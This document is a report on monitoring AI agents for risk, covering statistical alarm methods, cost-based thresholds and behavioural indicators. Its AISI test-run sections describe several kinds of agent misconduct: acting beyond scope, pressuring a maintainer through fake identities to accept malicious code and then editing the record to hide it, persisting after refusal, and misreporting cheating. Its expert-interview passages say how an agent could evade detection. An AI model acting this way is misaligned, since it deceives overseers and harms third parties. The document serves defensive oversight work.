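Suppose the company adds another indicator with the same 90% and 2% rates, and both fire in the same week. The company can multiply the odds by the second likelihood ratio if the two indicators are independent given the true state, meaning that once an analyst knows whether the week is risky, learning that one has fired gives no clue about the other. In that case, the odds rise from 45:999 to 2,025:999, and the chance of danger rises from 4.3% to about 67%.

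The second indicator may instead repeat the first. If one detector counts blocked requests in the server log and the other counts the same requests in a copy of that log, they will always fire together. The second alarm adds no information, so the chance stays at 4.3%. An analyst who multiplied the likelihood ratios anyway would overstate the chance about fifteenfold.

Most real pairs are somewhere in between. An expired password, for example, might cause both blocked requests and a drop in completed tasks. Suppose the second indicator fires in 30% of the harmless weeks in which the first has fired, and still fires in 90% of risky weeks. The second alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and the chance of danger rises only to 12%. To estimate the 30% figure, the company needs to look at harmless weeks in which the first indicator fired and count how often the second did too, because the second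 indicator's overall false-positive rate doesn't include this information.

An indicator that doesn't fire is also evidence. If the two indicators are independent and only the first fires, the chance of danger falls from 4.3% to about 0.5%.

The company also has to decide whether to raise an alarm only when both indicators fire or when either does. Assuming the indicators are independent, if it requires both, 67% of alarms will be true, but the detection rate will drop from 90% to 81%. If either is enough, it will catch 99% of risky weeks, but only about 2.4% of alarms will be true.

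Indicators are most useful together when they miss different failures. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compared a language model that judged agents' work with a statistical monitor that tracked their outputs, timing and tool use. When Dubey corrupted the material the agent was reading, the judge caught 18% of failures and the monitor caught all of them. The judge caught every failure in runs where the agent drifted from its goal. These figures come from one small set of runs, but they are a good reason to add a different kind of indicator rather than another version of the same one.

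### Adding up small deviations

Evidence can also build up from a single indicator over time. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far a count has exceeded its normal level:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − m − k)

S_t is the total after week t, x_t is that week's count and m is the normal mean. The rule subtracts the slack, k, every week to allow for ordinary variation. The organisation raises an alarm when S_t exceeds the alarm level, h. The total cannot fall below zero, so an agent's low counts in quiet months cannot offset a later rise.

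Suppose an agent normally has two blocked requests a week, so m = 2, and the company sets k = 1 and h = 6. Each week, the total changes by the number of blocked requests minus 3.

| Week | Blocked requests | Change | Running total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | +2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | +2 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | +3 | 8 |

The total passes 6 in week five and triggers an alarm. A rule that checked each week separately, with a limit of 7, would not have triggered one in any week.

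The comparison is fair because, with these settings, both rules raise a false alarm about once every 900 weeks per agent. This assumes that blocked requests in normal weeks follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. If the agent's average doubles to four blocked requests a week, the cumulative rule takes about 7 weeks on average to raise an alarm, and the single-week limit takes about 20. The single-week limit is better at catching a brief spike. A week with eight blocked requests would trigger it immediately but would raise the cumulative total only from 0 to 5.

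These waiting times are called average run lengths, and the software company SAS describes using them as one of the main ways to choose k and h. The run length should be long while behaviour is normal and short after it changes. The statistics program JMP sets k by default to half the shift the user wants to detect, so a k of 1 suits a rise of about two requests a week.

The cumulative-sum rule is closely related to Bayes' rule. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses CUSUM to detect when a language model's reasoning becomes confident, and gives the general form, in which each step adds the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. For a Poisson count x whose mean may have risen from 2 to 4, the logarithm is 0.693x − 2, which is proportional to x − 2.885. The ideal slack is therefore 0.885, and the company's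 slack of 1 is a round number close to it.

With this formula, the five weeks in the table are about 380 times more likely if the mean was 4 than if it was 2. That is strong evidence of a rise in blocked requests, but the rise may be harmless. To estimate the chance of danger, the company would also need to know how often such rises occur in risky and harmless cases.

Chivers, Nobles and Shaikh apply Bayesian accumulation to insider attacks. They update an estimate as each event arrives and use it to trigger a more detailed investigation. Their method can use evidence from several sources, including document access logs and financial records.

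### How well accumulation works on AI systems

Dubey gives the most direct evidence on agents. The main monitor learns from healthy runs to predict an agent's next step, and keeps a cumulative sum of its prediction errors. Dubey set the alarm level without examples of failure, by taking the highest score in each healthy run and choosing a level that only a fixed share of those runs, such as 5%, would exceed.

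Accumulation helped most when failures took a long time to unfold. Dubey compared this monitor with a simpler one that judged each step separately, using 1,002 runs with deliberately introduced failures. The accumulating monitor's detection rate was 40 percentage points higher when at least nine steps remained after the failure began, but 9 points higher when three or fewer remained.

The alarm level transferred badly between models. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on one model and used it on another, it did little better than chance and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the new model restored most of its accuracy. An organisation that replaces an agent's model should therefore reset m, k and h along with the baseline.

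*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a weaker result for long conversations. A cumulative-sum rule developed on one model and applied unchanged to two others detected only 6 of 18 conversations with drifting performance on one and 1 of 18 on the other. A simple threshold on another measure caught more, but raised alarms in up to half of the stable conversations. Some of the decline began in the first turn, before the monitor had collected any baseline, and a baseline that already includes a decline makes it look normal.

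The usual run-length calculations also assume that one week's count does not depend on the previous week's. An agent that remembers earlier work may break this assumption. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking instead for a change in how each observation depends on those before it. A simpler precaution is to run the rule on several months of harmless logs and count the alarms, rather than relying on the Poisson figure.

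### Choosing the alarm level

A lower alarm level catches more harm but also produces more false alarms. *A System Dynamics Model for Investigating Early Detection of Insider Threat Risk* (Moore, Mundie and Collins, 2013) shows this with two overlapping curves, one for the risk scores of harmless employees and one for those of malicious employees. No alarm level separates the two groups completely, so an organisation has to decide which errors it would rather make.

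Costs give it a way to decide. Let p be the chance that a case is risky, F the cost of responding to a false alarm, and M the loss that a response would have prevented. Not responding costs p × M on average, and responding costs (1 − p) × F in false alarms. The organisation should respond when the first is larger, which means when

p > F ÷ (F + M)

Suppose looking into a false alarm costs $400 of an analyst's time and a missed case costs $20,000. An investigation is then worthwhile if the chance of danger is above about 2%, so an alarm that indicates a 4.3% chance justifies one. Shutting the agent down might cost $20,000 if the alarm is false, because customers depend on it. A shutdown is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above 50%, and the company would want the second, independent indicator to fire first.

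An organisation choosing an alarm level for a score can add up the expected costs for each of several levels. The rates below are invented, and the costs cover 100,000 agent-weeks, 100 of which are risky.

| Alarm level | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Cost if a miss costs $20,000 | Cost if a miss costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 10% | $4.04 million | $4.20 million |
| Medium | 90% | 2% | $1.00 million | $1.80 million |
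| High | 70% | 0.2% | $0.68 million | $3.08 million |
| Very high | 40% | 0.02% | $1.21 million | $6.01 million |

With the smaller loss, the high level is cheapest, even though the average alarm at the medium level is worth investigating. This is because moving from high to medium catches 20 more risky weeks but adds about 1,800 false alarms. Only 1.1% of the additional alarms are true, which is below the 2% cut-off. If a miss costs $100,000, the cut-off falls to 0.4% and the medium level becomes the better choice.

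Both costs are hard to estimate. Moore and colleagues point out that false alarms can wrongly implicate innocent people. The cost of each false alarm may also rise as the number of false alarms grows. Axelsson expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms, including the true ones. An organisation should therefore check that its analysts can handle the number of alarms its preferred level will produce.

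### How delay reduces the time to intervene

The formula treats M as fixed, but a later response prevents less of the loss. If the agent in the blocked-requests example causes harm at the end of week six, an alarm at the end of week five leaves a week to intervene. If the logs reach the analyst a week late, the alarm comes at the end of week six and leaves no time to intervene. Lowering h from 6 to 4 would bring the alarm forward to week four but cause more false alarms. Getting the logs to the analyst on time would also gain a week, without adding false alarms.

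Moore and colleagues simulated this kind of delay for human insiders. From a quick analysis of 60 cases, they estimated that organisations pass 88% of technical warning signs to an analyst but only 9% of behavioural ones, such as conflict at work. When they raised the behavioural share to 90% in the simulation, the time to detection fell from about 63 weeks to about 33. This reduction came entirely from passing on information that someone in the organisation already had, but its size is only illustrative because they relied partly on intuition for the inputs.

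Waiting can still be sensible when a single signal is weak. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every signal is costly when hackers are rare, while ignoring signals makes the detection system useless. With agents, though, there may be little time to wait. In a collection of 771 failed agent runs that Dubey took from another project, 61% ended within three steps of the start of the failure. With the false-alarm rate limited to 5%, the accumulating monitor caught only about 5% of the failures. Because an alarm will come too late for harm this fast, an organisation needs a control that blocks the action.

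### Scores, expert weights and Bayesian networks

Organisations with many indicators need a way to combine them. The simplest score counts how many have fired. A weighted score gives each indicator its own weight, often chosen by experts, and adds up the weights of those that have fired. A Bayesian network represents the indicators and the risk as linked variables and gives a probability of risk for every combination of indicators, so it can account for indicators that repeat or reinforce each other.

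A weighted sum can give the exact answer if the indicators are independent given the true state and each weight is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. In the example with two indicators, the score starts at −6.9, the natural logarithm of odds of 1 to 999. Each alarm adds 3.8, so the total after two alarms is 0.7, which converts to the same 67%. Expert scores rarely work this way. Experts typically rate concern from 0 to 100, include no starting figure for the base rate, and subtract nothing when an indicator doesn't raise an alarm.

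Two studies compared these methods by testing how well each reproduced experts' judgements of invented employees. For *Identifying at-Risk Employees*, Greitzer, Noonan and colleagues asked ten staff, nine of them human-resources professionals, to rank 24 cases using 12 behavioural indicators. For *Modeling Expert Judgments of Insider Threat Using Ontology Structure* (2019), Greitzer, Purl and colleagues collected 315 case rankings from seven insider-threat experts. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the experts' judgements that each method accounts for, where 1 is a perfect match.

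| Method | Greitzer and colleagues, 2010 | Greitzer and colleagues, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Count of indicators | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Sum of experts' ratings for each indicator | Not tested | 0.48 |
| Count by type of indicator, with fitted weights | Not tested | 0.54 |
| Weighted sum fitted to the experts' judgements | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Bayesian network | 0.60 | Not tested |
| Neural network | 0.61 | Not tested |

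Plain counting did badly in both studies because the experts considered some indicators far more serious than others. Once a method used weights, extra complexity added little. In the 2010 study, the Bayesian network beat the weighted sum by less than 0.01. The 2019 study fitted a separate weight for each indicator to the same rankings that the method was meant to reproduce, so its 0.76 is an upper limit.

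The 2010 test was also easier than it looks, because the researchers left out one expert at a time but the other nine had judged the same 24 cases. The result therefore shows how well a method predicts a new expert's opinion of familiar cases, but is little evidence of how well it would do on new ones.

Simply adding up indicator scores misses the effect of some combinations. Greitzer (2022) describes two invented employees with almost the same total score. One was self-centred, callous and manipulative, and scored 182. The other was manipulative, worked unusual hours and had tried and failed to use privileges, and scored 180. When experts ranked 57 cases by seriousness, they placed the first employee 47th and the second 14th. A failed attempt to use privileges may look worse alongside other signs, and a simple sum can't account for that.

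Greitzer also found that experts' concern about an indicator fades slowly and roughly linearly with time. Most scores keep old alarms at full weight, but the cumulative-sum rule reduces their effect over time because every ordinary week lowers the total by k.

A Bayesian network can represent such combinations, but someone has to supply the probabilities. Twelve yes-or-no indicators have 4,096 combinations. Greitzer, Noonan and colleagues had experts rate only 110 scenarios and used an algorithm to estimate the rest. They still preferred the network, partly because it can fall back on base rates when data on an indicator is missing. *Bayesian network model for predicting insider threats* (Axelrad, Sticha and colleagues, 2013) used a survey of ordinary participants to refine a network of insiders' motivation and psychology. Such a survey can show how traits correlate in the general population,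 but it cannot provide a detection rate for malicious insiders.

None of these results shows that a method can find real insiders. Experts may share the same mistakes, and a method that reproduces their opinions will reproduce those mistakes too. Both groups of researchers acknowledge that only a test on real cases would show whether their methods work.

For agents, Dubey found that weighting indicators equally can be worse than using one good indicator alone. On a public benchmark of 604 agent runs, one monitor ranked an unsafe run above a safe one 78% of the time. Another did so 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Combining the two with equal weight gave between 44% and 46%, so the poor monitor cancelled out the benefit of the good one. An organisation should measure each indicator separately before combining them. A weighted sum of measured likelihood ratios is a sensible starting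 point, and a network becomes worth the effort when indicators clearly depend on each other or data is often missing.

### A specification for any indicator

These calculations depend on choices that a team can easily leave unstated, such as the unit or the source of the baseline. Writing them down before switching on a detector lets someone else check them. The specification below uses the blocked-requests example.

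| Field | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk hypothesis | The harm that may be developing, and why it would produce this pattern | The agent is trying to reach data outside its scope, so the system blocks more of its requests |
| Unit | What counts as one case | One agent, on one model version, for one week |
| Data | The logs and fields that the detector needs | Server access log, task tickets, record of model changes |
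| Window | How much past activity counts, and when it restarts | Running total, updated weekly and reset when the model or permissions change |
| Baseline | The normal level, and where it comes from | Two blocked requests a week, from 12 weeks of comparable agents with no known incident |
| Threshold | The alarm level and the false alarms it should produce | k = 1, h = 6; about one false alarm per 900 agent-weeks, to be checked against past logs |
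| Harmless explanations | Innocent causes to rule out first | Expired password, automatic retries, larger tasks, newly tightened permissions |
| Owner | The person who maintains the indicator and answers its alarms | A named security analyst, with a named deputy |
| Response | What the owner does, and how soon | Compare the requests with the task tickets within one working day; restrict access if they remain unexplained |

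The example includes no detection rate because the company has no harmful cases to measure it on. The company can predict how many false alarms its analysts will face, but it cannot yet calculate what share of alarms will be true. It should record the detection rate as unknown until it has tested the indicator on harmful runs.

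## Indicators in an agent's behaviour

Few organisations have harmful runs to learn from, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, recorded ten in July 2026. These runs came from unusual tests, so they are more useful for seeing what harmful behaviour looks like than for estimating how common it is.

### AISI's 122 test runs

The tests took place on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data by breaking into the simulated systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of a new range with an existing one, using seven models over 122 runs. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

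In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

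Unsanctioned actions occurred in about 21% of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 3% of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither figure is a base rate for a company's agents, because the test conditions differed from ordinary deployment. AISI tested the models in configurations that the public cannot buy. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that no solution existed within the rules. The runs were not independent either, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

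AISI discovered the problem on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. The behaviour had begun on 25 July, and The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* reports that the most serious sequence lasted 34.5 hours. Many agent failures end within a few steps, but this one lasted long enough for an indicator to be useful. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time, but has since begun to introduce it.

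### Six families of indicators

The table lists six kinds of behaviour that an organisation can look for in its own agents. All six are informed guesses for now.

| Family | Risk hypothesis | Observables | Pattern | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting outside scope | The agent will use any route to its goal, including systems whose owners never agreed | The target of each action; the written scope of the task | Repeated actions on unlisted targets, or one action on a forbidden target | The scope list is out of date |
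| Growing access | The agent is gaining more reach than its work needs, so a later fault could do more damage | Permissions held and used; who requested them; systems contacted | Reach grows over several weeks while the tasks stay much the same | The agent has new duties |
| Persistence after refusal | The agent treats a limit as an obstacle to get around | Refusals, the reasons for them and the agent's next actions | The agent tries another route to the thing it could not have | The error message suggested the other route |
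| Output out of proportion to the task | The agent is pursuing a broader goal than the one in its instructions | Files changed, records read and messages sent; the size of the task | Output far exceeds that of comparable tasks | The task was larger than its description |
| Mismatch between report and action | The agent's reports hide behaviour that people would otherwise correct | The agent's reports; an independent log of its actions | Reports repeatedly omit or misstate actions that a reviewer would question | A tool wrongly reported success |
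| Unexplained acquisition of resources | The agent could continue working outside the organisation's control | New accounts, servers, keys and spending | The agent obtains something that no task requires, and it remains after the task ends | An engineer forgot to close a test account |

### Acting outside scope

An organisation can detect actions outside an agent's scope only if it has defined the scope. According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but did not specify how the agents could use the open internet. All 19 unsanctioned actions took place there.

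A detector should sort targets into allowed, forbidden and unlisted. A single action on a forbidden target should trigger an alert. Unlisted targets will include many ordinary ones, such as websites with software documentation, so the detector needs to compare their count with a baseline. Reading the unlisted targets every few weeks will also reveal gaps in the scope list.

The comparison should not depend on the agent's own understanding of its scope. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent mistook two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets after finding coincidental matches in keywords and internet records. Its reasoning traces show that it concluded GitHub, which hosted the code, was probably real, yet it still appears to have treated the developers as part of the exercise. An analyst who read only the agent's explanation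 might have thought it was following its instructions.

Agents can attempt to go outside scope fairly often in tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an out-of-scope or forbidden action that a model takes as a shortcut to its goal. Every model in the analysis attempted to cheat in some of AISI's cybersecurity tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives the rate as 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it cheated, so a company can't estimate the rate from how well a model performs.

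The attempts ranged from searching the internet for the solution to attacking the machine running the model. An alarm that treated them all alike would have gone off in about one in eight GPT-5.6 Sol runs. A company would do better to grade out-of-scope actions by target, reviewing unauthorised searches weekly and responding immediately to attacks on its own systems.

### Growing access

Counting an agent's permissions is a reasonable start. Suppose an agent has 10 permissions in March and uses 8 of them. In June it has 25 and still uses 8, so the share it uses has fallen from 80% to 32%. The agent may have done nothing wrong, but anyone who hijacks it can now use the other 17 as well.

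It also matters who requested the extra permissions. If engineers added them for convenience, the problem lies mainly in the organisation's controls. If the agent requested them during tasks that did not need them, its behaviour deserves investigation.

A count of an agent's permissions misses dangerous combinations. Suppose a customer-support agent can read customer records, and a manager later allows it to email outside addresses. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but together they let the agent send customer records out of the company. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* identifies this as a general property of attacks on agents, in which authorised actions cause harm only in combination. An organisation can list the combinations that would allow serious harm and raise an alert when an agent first acquires one.

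An agent with broad access may never need another permission. A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that such an agent, if it were trying to avoid detection, would first identify the security tools monitoring it and then use only approved software. The director expected the most visible signs to be access to parts of a system that nobody had used before and new request routes appearing over a short period. A detector can count an agent's first-time contacts with each system, but the count will also jump when the agent starts a new kind of task, so the detector needs data on which task each contact belongs to.

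### Persistence after refusal

Organisations should record when people reject an agent's code, decline its requests for approval or correct it, as well as technical refusals such as blocked requests, which are the easiest to log. In AISI's most serious case, a GitHub user flagged an agent's proposed code as malicious. iTnews reports that the agent denied wrongdoing, then replaced the harmful part with a new variant while claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake. A detector that read only server logs would have missed this exchange, because the user objected in a written comment.

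An analyst who sees persistence should first check whether the task was possible. In one of AISI's earlier tests, a configuration error made the task impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt caused no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

An impossible task may explain an agent's persistence without making it acceptable. In some of the July runs, agents went beyond their scope even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. Correcting faulty tasks should reduce the number of alerts, but a company should still investigate those that remain.

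Ambiguous answers cause a related problem. In a later AISI simulation, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. The model sometimes treated this as approval, even when its reasoning included the observation that the reply was probably automated, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). An approval system should answer yes or no, and treat no answer as a no. The log needs to include both the request and the answer so that an analyst can tell whether the agent had permission.

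### Output out of proportion to the task

All three experts who assessed behavioural signs for Bollinger and colleagues considered output patterns the most reliable. One reason was that an agent may do far more than its goal requires, while a human attacker has limited time and energy and tends to do the minimum. One expert contrasted a person who disguises a single function in a program with an agent that disguises the entire codebase.

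The experts also looked for a mismatch between skill and goal, such as methods at the level of a state intelligence service used against a trivial target. In AISI's July incident, for example, the agent ran an elaborate deception against real people to solve a practice exercise.

However, the experts were considering how to distinguish an autonomous AI system from a person using AI to carry out an attack. A company that monitors its own agents already knows they are AI systems, and harmless agents may be just as thorough as harmful ones. The company should therefore compare an agent's output with the output from that agent's harmless runs on similar tasks.

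Suppose a company has logs of 500 harmless bug fixes by one version of a coding agent. Half the fixes changed three files or fewer, and 99% changed 20 or fewer. An alarm that goes off when a fix changes more than 20 files would produce about one false alarm per 100 harmless fixes. A fix that changes 240 files is worth checking, though the developer may have asked the agent to rename something throughout the program.

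Counting files would not have flagged the AWS agent that deleted a production environment, because a short command can destroy a whole system. A measure of output should therefore include what the agent's actions affect, such as the number of customers who depend on a system it changes.

The mix of tools an agent uses can also be informative. A machine-learning engineer suggested to Bollinger and colleagues that analysts look for a fall in save-and-commit operations together with a sustained rise in code execution. This pattern could mean that the agent is running programs for a purpose other than its assigned work, but it could equally mean that the agent is stuck on a difficult bug and keeps rerunning the same test.

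### Mismatch between report and action

People often supervise an agent by reading its reports, so they may miss problems the reports leave out. Bollinger and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Apollo Research in which an AI trading model under pressure to improve its results used insider information and, when questioned, fabricated legal justifications. A supervisor could have detected this only by comparing the model's explanation with a separate record of what it had done.

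Asking an agent directly whether it has misbehaved is unreliable. When AISI asked models whether they had taken prohibited or suspicious actions, the models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but described it as allowed, which may have been a genuine misunderstanding.

AISI also examined the models' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes while it works. Models often wrote nothing about the cheating action. In other cases, they considered whether the action would be cheating and then took it anyway. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* calls for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

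AISI therefore monitors sequences of actions. Many suspicious actions look harmless by themselves. For example, editing an old comment is routine, but editing it just after someone has questioned it may be an attempt to hide something. The monitor is another language model, which reads the whole run and labels both the run and its individual actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives and tested it on cases of cheating that people had identified. AISI treats the resulting rates as minimums because the monitor may still miss some attempts.

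A company can build a simpler detector by comparing an agent's reports with ordinary logs. Many reports contain claims that software can check, such as "changed two files" or "all tests passed". Omissions are harder to judge because a useful summary leaves out most of what happened. The company can solve this by listing the actions that every report must mention, such as deletions, new accounts, changed permissions and messages to outsiders.

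Suppose an agent takes 20 listed actions in a month and leaves six out of its reports. If the six are a random mixture, the agent may just write poor summaries. If all six are deletions, while the reports mention every routine action, concealment becomes more plausible. Even if the agent isn't concealing anything, the company has a problem to fix, because its staff are making decisions without knowing about the deletions.

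### Unexplained acquisition of resources

Agents often need temporary files, accounts or computing power, so acquiring resources is suspicious mainly when no task explains it. In AISI's July tests, according to iTnews, GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with several outside internet services and used public services to make its own attack tools reachable from the internet. Agents in four Mythos 5 runs also made their tools reachable this way.

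Stopping an agent doesn't remove what it has acquired. AISI had to work with GitHub to clear up material that its agents had left on the site. A company can look for leftovers by taking an inventory before and after each task and raising an alert for any account, server, key or scheduled program that has neither an owner nor a remaining purpose. It will see resources on its own systems directly, but may have to infer that outside accounts exist from confirmation emails, payments or network traffic.

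Traffic to inference providers, the companies that run AI models for others, is another source of evidence. The cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that a standard system needs at least 8 to 16 specialised processors to run a frontier model. Most agents that use such models therefore have to send their reasoning to a small number of providers. The director called monitoring this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today".

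Inside a company, monitoring which machines contact inference providers is best at finding unapproved agents. If a machine with no approved agent starts contacting a provider, either an employee has installed an agent or one is running where it should not be. The method is much weaker for approved agents, which contact the same providers all day. It also misses agents that run a small model entirely on a local machine, although interviewees considered such models' reasoning very limited.

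### How Bollinger and colleagues ranked 12 traces

The six families overlap with a list of 12 observable traces by Bollinger and colleagues. They drew on their 14 interviews and rated each trace on how feasible it is to detect and how valuable it would be.

| Observable trace | Feasibility | Detection value |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts in which users report non-compliant or manipulative behaviour | High | High |
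| Over-thorough output, or skill out of proportion to the goal | High | High |
| Network traffic to inference providers | Medium | High |
| Plausible justifications that obscure what a system is doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies of the system spreading | Low (high with regulatory access) | High |
| Procurement, budget and regulatory records that show institutional drift | High | Medium |
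| Public code activity, leaked keys and unapproved AI use | High | Medium |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Information about a vendor's security and suppliers before deployment | Medium | Medium |
| Recurring habits in agents' infrastructure, such as preferred domain names | Medium | Medium |
| Unusual decisions, including the replay of patterns from training data | Medium | Medium |
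| Continuous activity, or activity too fast for a person | Medium | Low |

Timing came last because the experts thought an agent could easily disguise it. One recalled that defenders used to identify automated attacks by their regular rhythm, until attackers began to randomise their timing. Another expected a rogue AI system to work during office hours and pause overnight. The remaining expert doubted that an agent would need to disguise its timing, since one with no deadline could split a large job into ordinary steps and do them at an ordinary pace.

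AISI's tests give another reason for caution about timing, because an alarm for agents that work through the night would have gone off during both unsanctioned and requested work. The most serious unsanctioned sequence in July lasted 34.5 hours. In a later test on a different range, GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to do what AISI had asked, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

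The experts had mixed views on unusual decisions as an indicator. They saw almost no difference between autonomous and human-directed AI in small choices, such as how to respond to a blocked connection, but larger decisions could be more revealing. One expert described an AI system that had tried to submit fabricated research to an open-source repository, which would make little sense for a human attacker.

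Only three of the 14 interviewees rated these behavioural signs, and they had no confirmed case of an autonomous rogue attack to draw on. The ratings also assume an investigator who works mainly from public sources, which is why unexpected outside connections received a low feasibility rating. But AISI discovered its July incident through such a connection, because it was monitoring its own network. A company can do the same, and can also see refusals and permission changes, which are not among the 12 traces.

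### When a change to the agent ends the baseline

Most of these indicators need a baseline, which describes one version of an agent in one working environment. AISI's simulations of supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people then install, show how much can change when a developer releases a new model. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that AISI ran the simulation without internet access, switched off the model's cyber classifiers and supplied a summary of earlier failed attempts. The attacks were outside the scope of the security test the model was supposed to carry out.

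Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. A company that switched from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra under the same test conditions would have seen the rate rise more than fourfold. These rates don't describe ordinary use, and AISI says the main limitation is that the models may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation.

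GPT-6 Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. A company that treated such requests as a sign of caution would have considered GPT-6 Astra the safest of the three, even though it attacked most often.

By contrast, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take excessive access or circumvent controls in realistic browsing and workplace environments. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that result. The result does not contradict AISI's, because the tasks and safeguards were different, and an upgrade can make an agent safer at office work but more dangerous in security testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, so a company needs to test the new model on the tasks it will use the model for.

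Even an improvement in performance can make a baseline misleading. On AISI's later range, GPT-6.2 Astra finished in a median of 15.4 hours, about a third of GPT-6 Astra's time, and GPT-5.6 Sol never finished. An alarm based on GPT-6 Astra's normal working time would flag the newer model's speed as an anomaly.

**Instructions** can change an agent's behaviour without any change to the model. AISI rewrote its simulation instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope, but GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. Clearer instructions may therefore lower the normal number of out-of-scope actions without removing the need for an alarm. The company should count these actions again after changing the instructions, because a number that was normal before may now be a warning sign.

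New tools give an agent new ways to act, and they can also change what the log records. If one new tool combines five file operations, an agent doing the same work will appear to do a fifth as much. If a tool starts returning more search results, the agent may read more files for an innocent reason. Suppliers sometimes make such changes without telling customers.

**Memory** is the hardest of the four to handle because an agent may update it in every session. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* warns that a malicious document from a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests for attacks that build up across sessions. A company can't restart its baseline every time an agent saves a note, but it can log each addition with its source, keep dated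 copies of the memory, and restart the baseline after a bulk import or a change to the rules for saving. If the agent behaves oddly, an analyst can run the same task with an older copy and see whether the behaviour disappears.

### What old logs can still establish

Old logs still have some use after a baseline expires. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how much an organisation can learn from them before it changes an agent. Its main example is an approval gate, which checks a risk score for each action. When the score is too high, a stopping gate ends the run, while a retry gate refuses the action and lets the agent try something else.

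The method replays each logged run up to the first point where the new rule would have led to a different action from the old one. If there is no such point, the logged outcome still applies. If the new rule would have stopped the run, the organisation has to state in advance how it values a stopped run, for example as a failed task with no further harm. If the agent would have continued along a different path, the log usually cannot show what would have happened next.

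Suppose four actions in a run have risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, and the organisation wants a gate that stops any action scoring above 0.94. The gate would have ended the run at the third action, preventing any harm from the fourth but not from the second. If the log records only whether the run was harmful, the organisation cannot tell which action caused the harm, or whether the gate would have prevented it. In one experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the lack of step-by-step harm records raised, by up to 2.5 times, the highest level of harm that they could not rule out.

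Retry gates make it harder to design indicators of persistence after refusal. If the old system never refused anything, its logs provide no baseline for what the agent does after a refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that a log of 7,200 runs was not enough to decide whether to adopt either of two retry gates. They then restored saved copies of the environment at the points where each gate would have acted, and reran only those runs. This led to the same decisions as live testing with about half as many calls to the agent, provided the organisation already had the log.

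Replay also depends on everything else staying the same. If a tool changes without notice, or the model changes while its product name stays the same, the old runs are no longer representative. Telling the agent about the new gate can have the same effect, because the agent may act differently before the gate has blocked anything. The specification for each indicator should therefore list the versions of the model, instructions and tools that the baseline covers, and the date of the memory copy.

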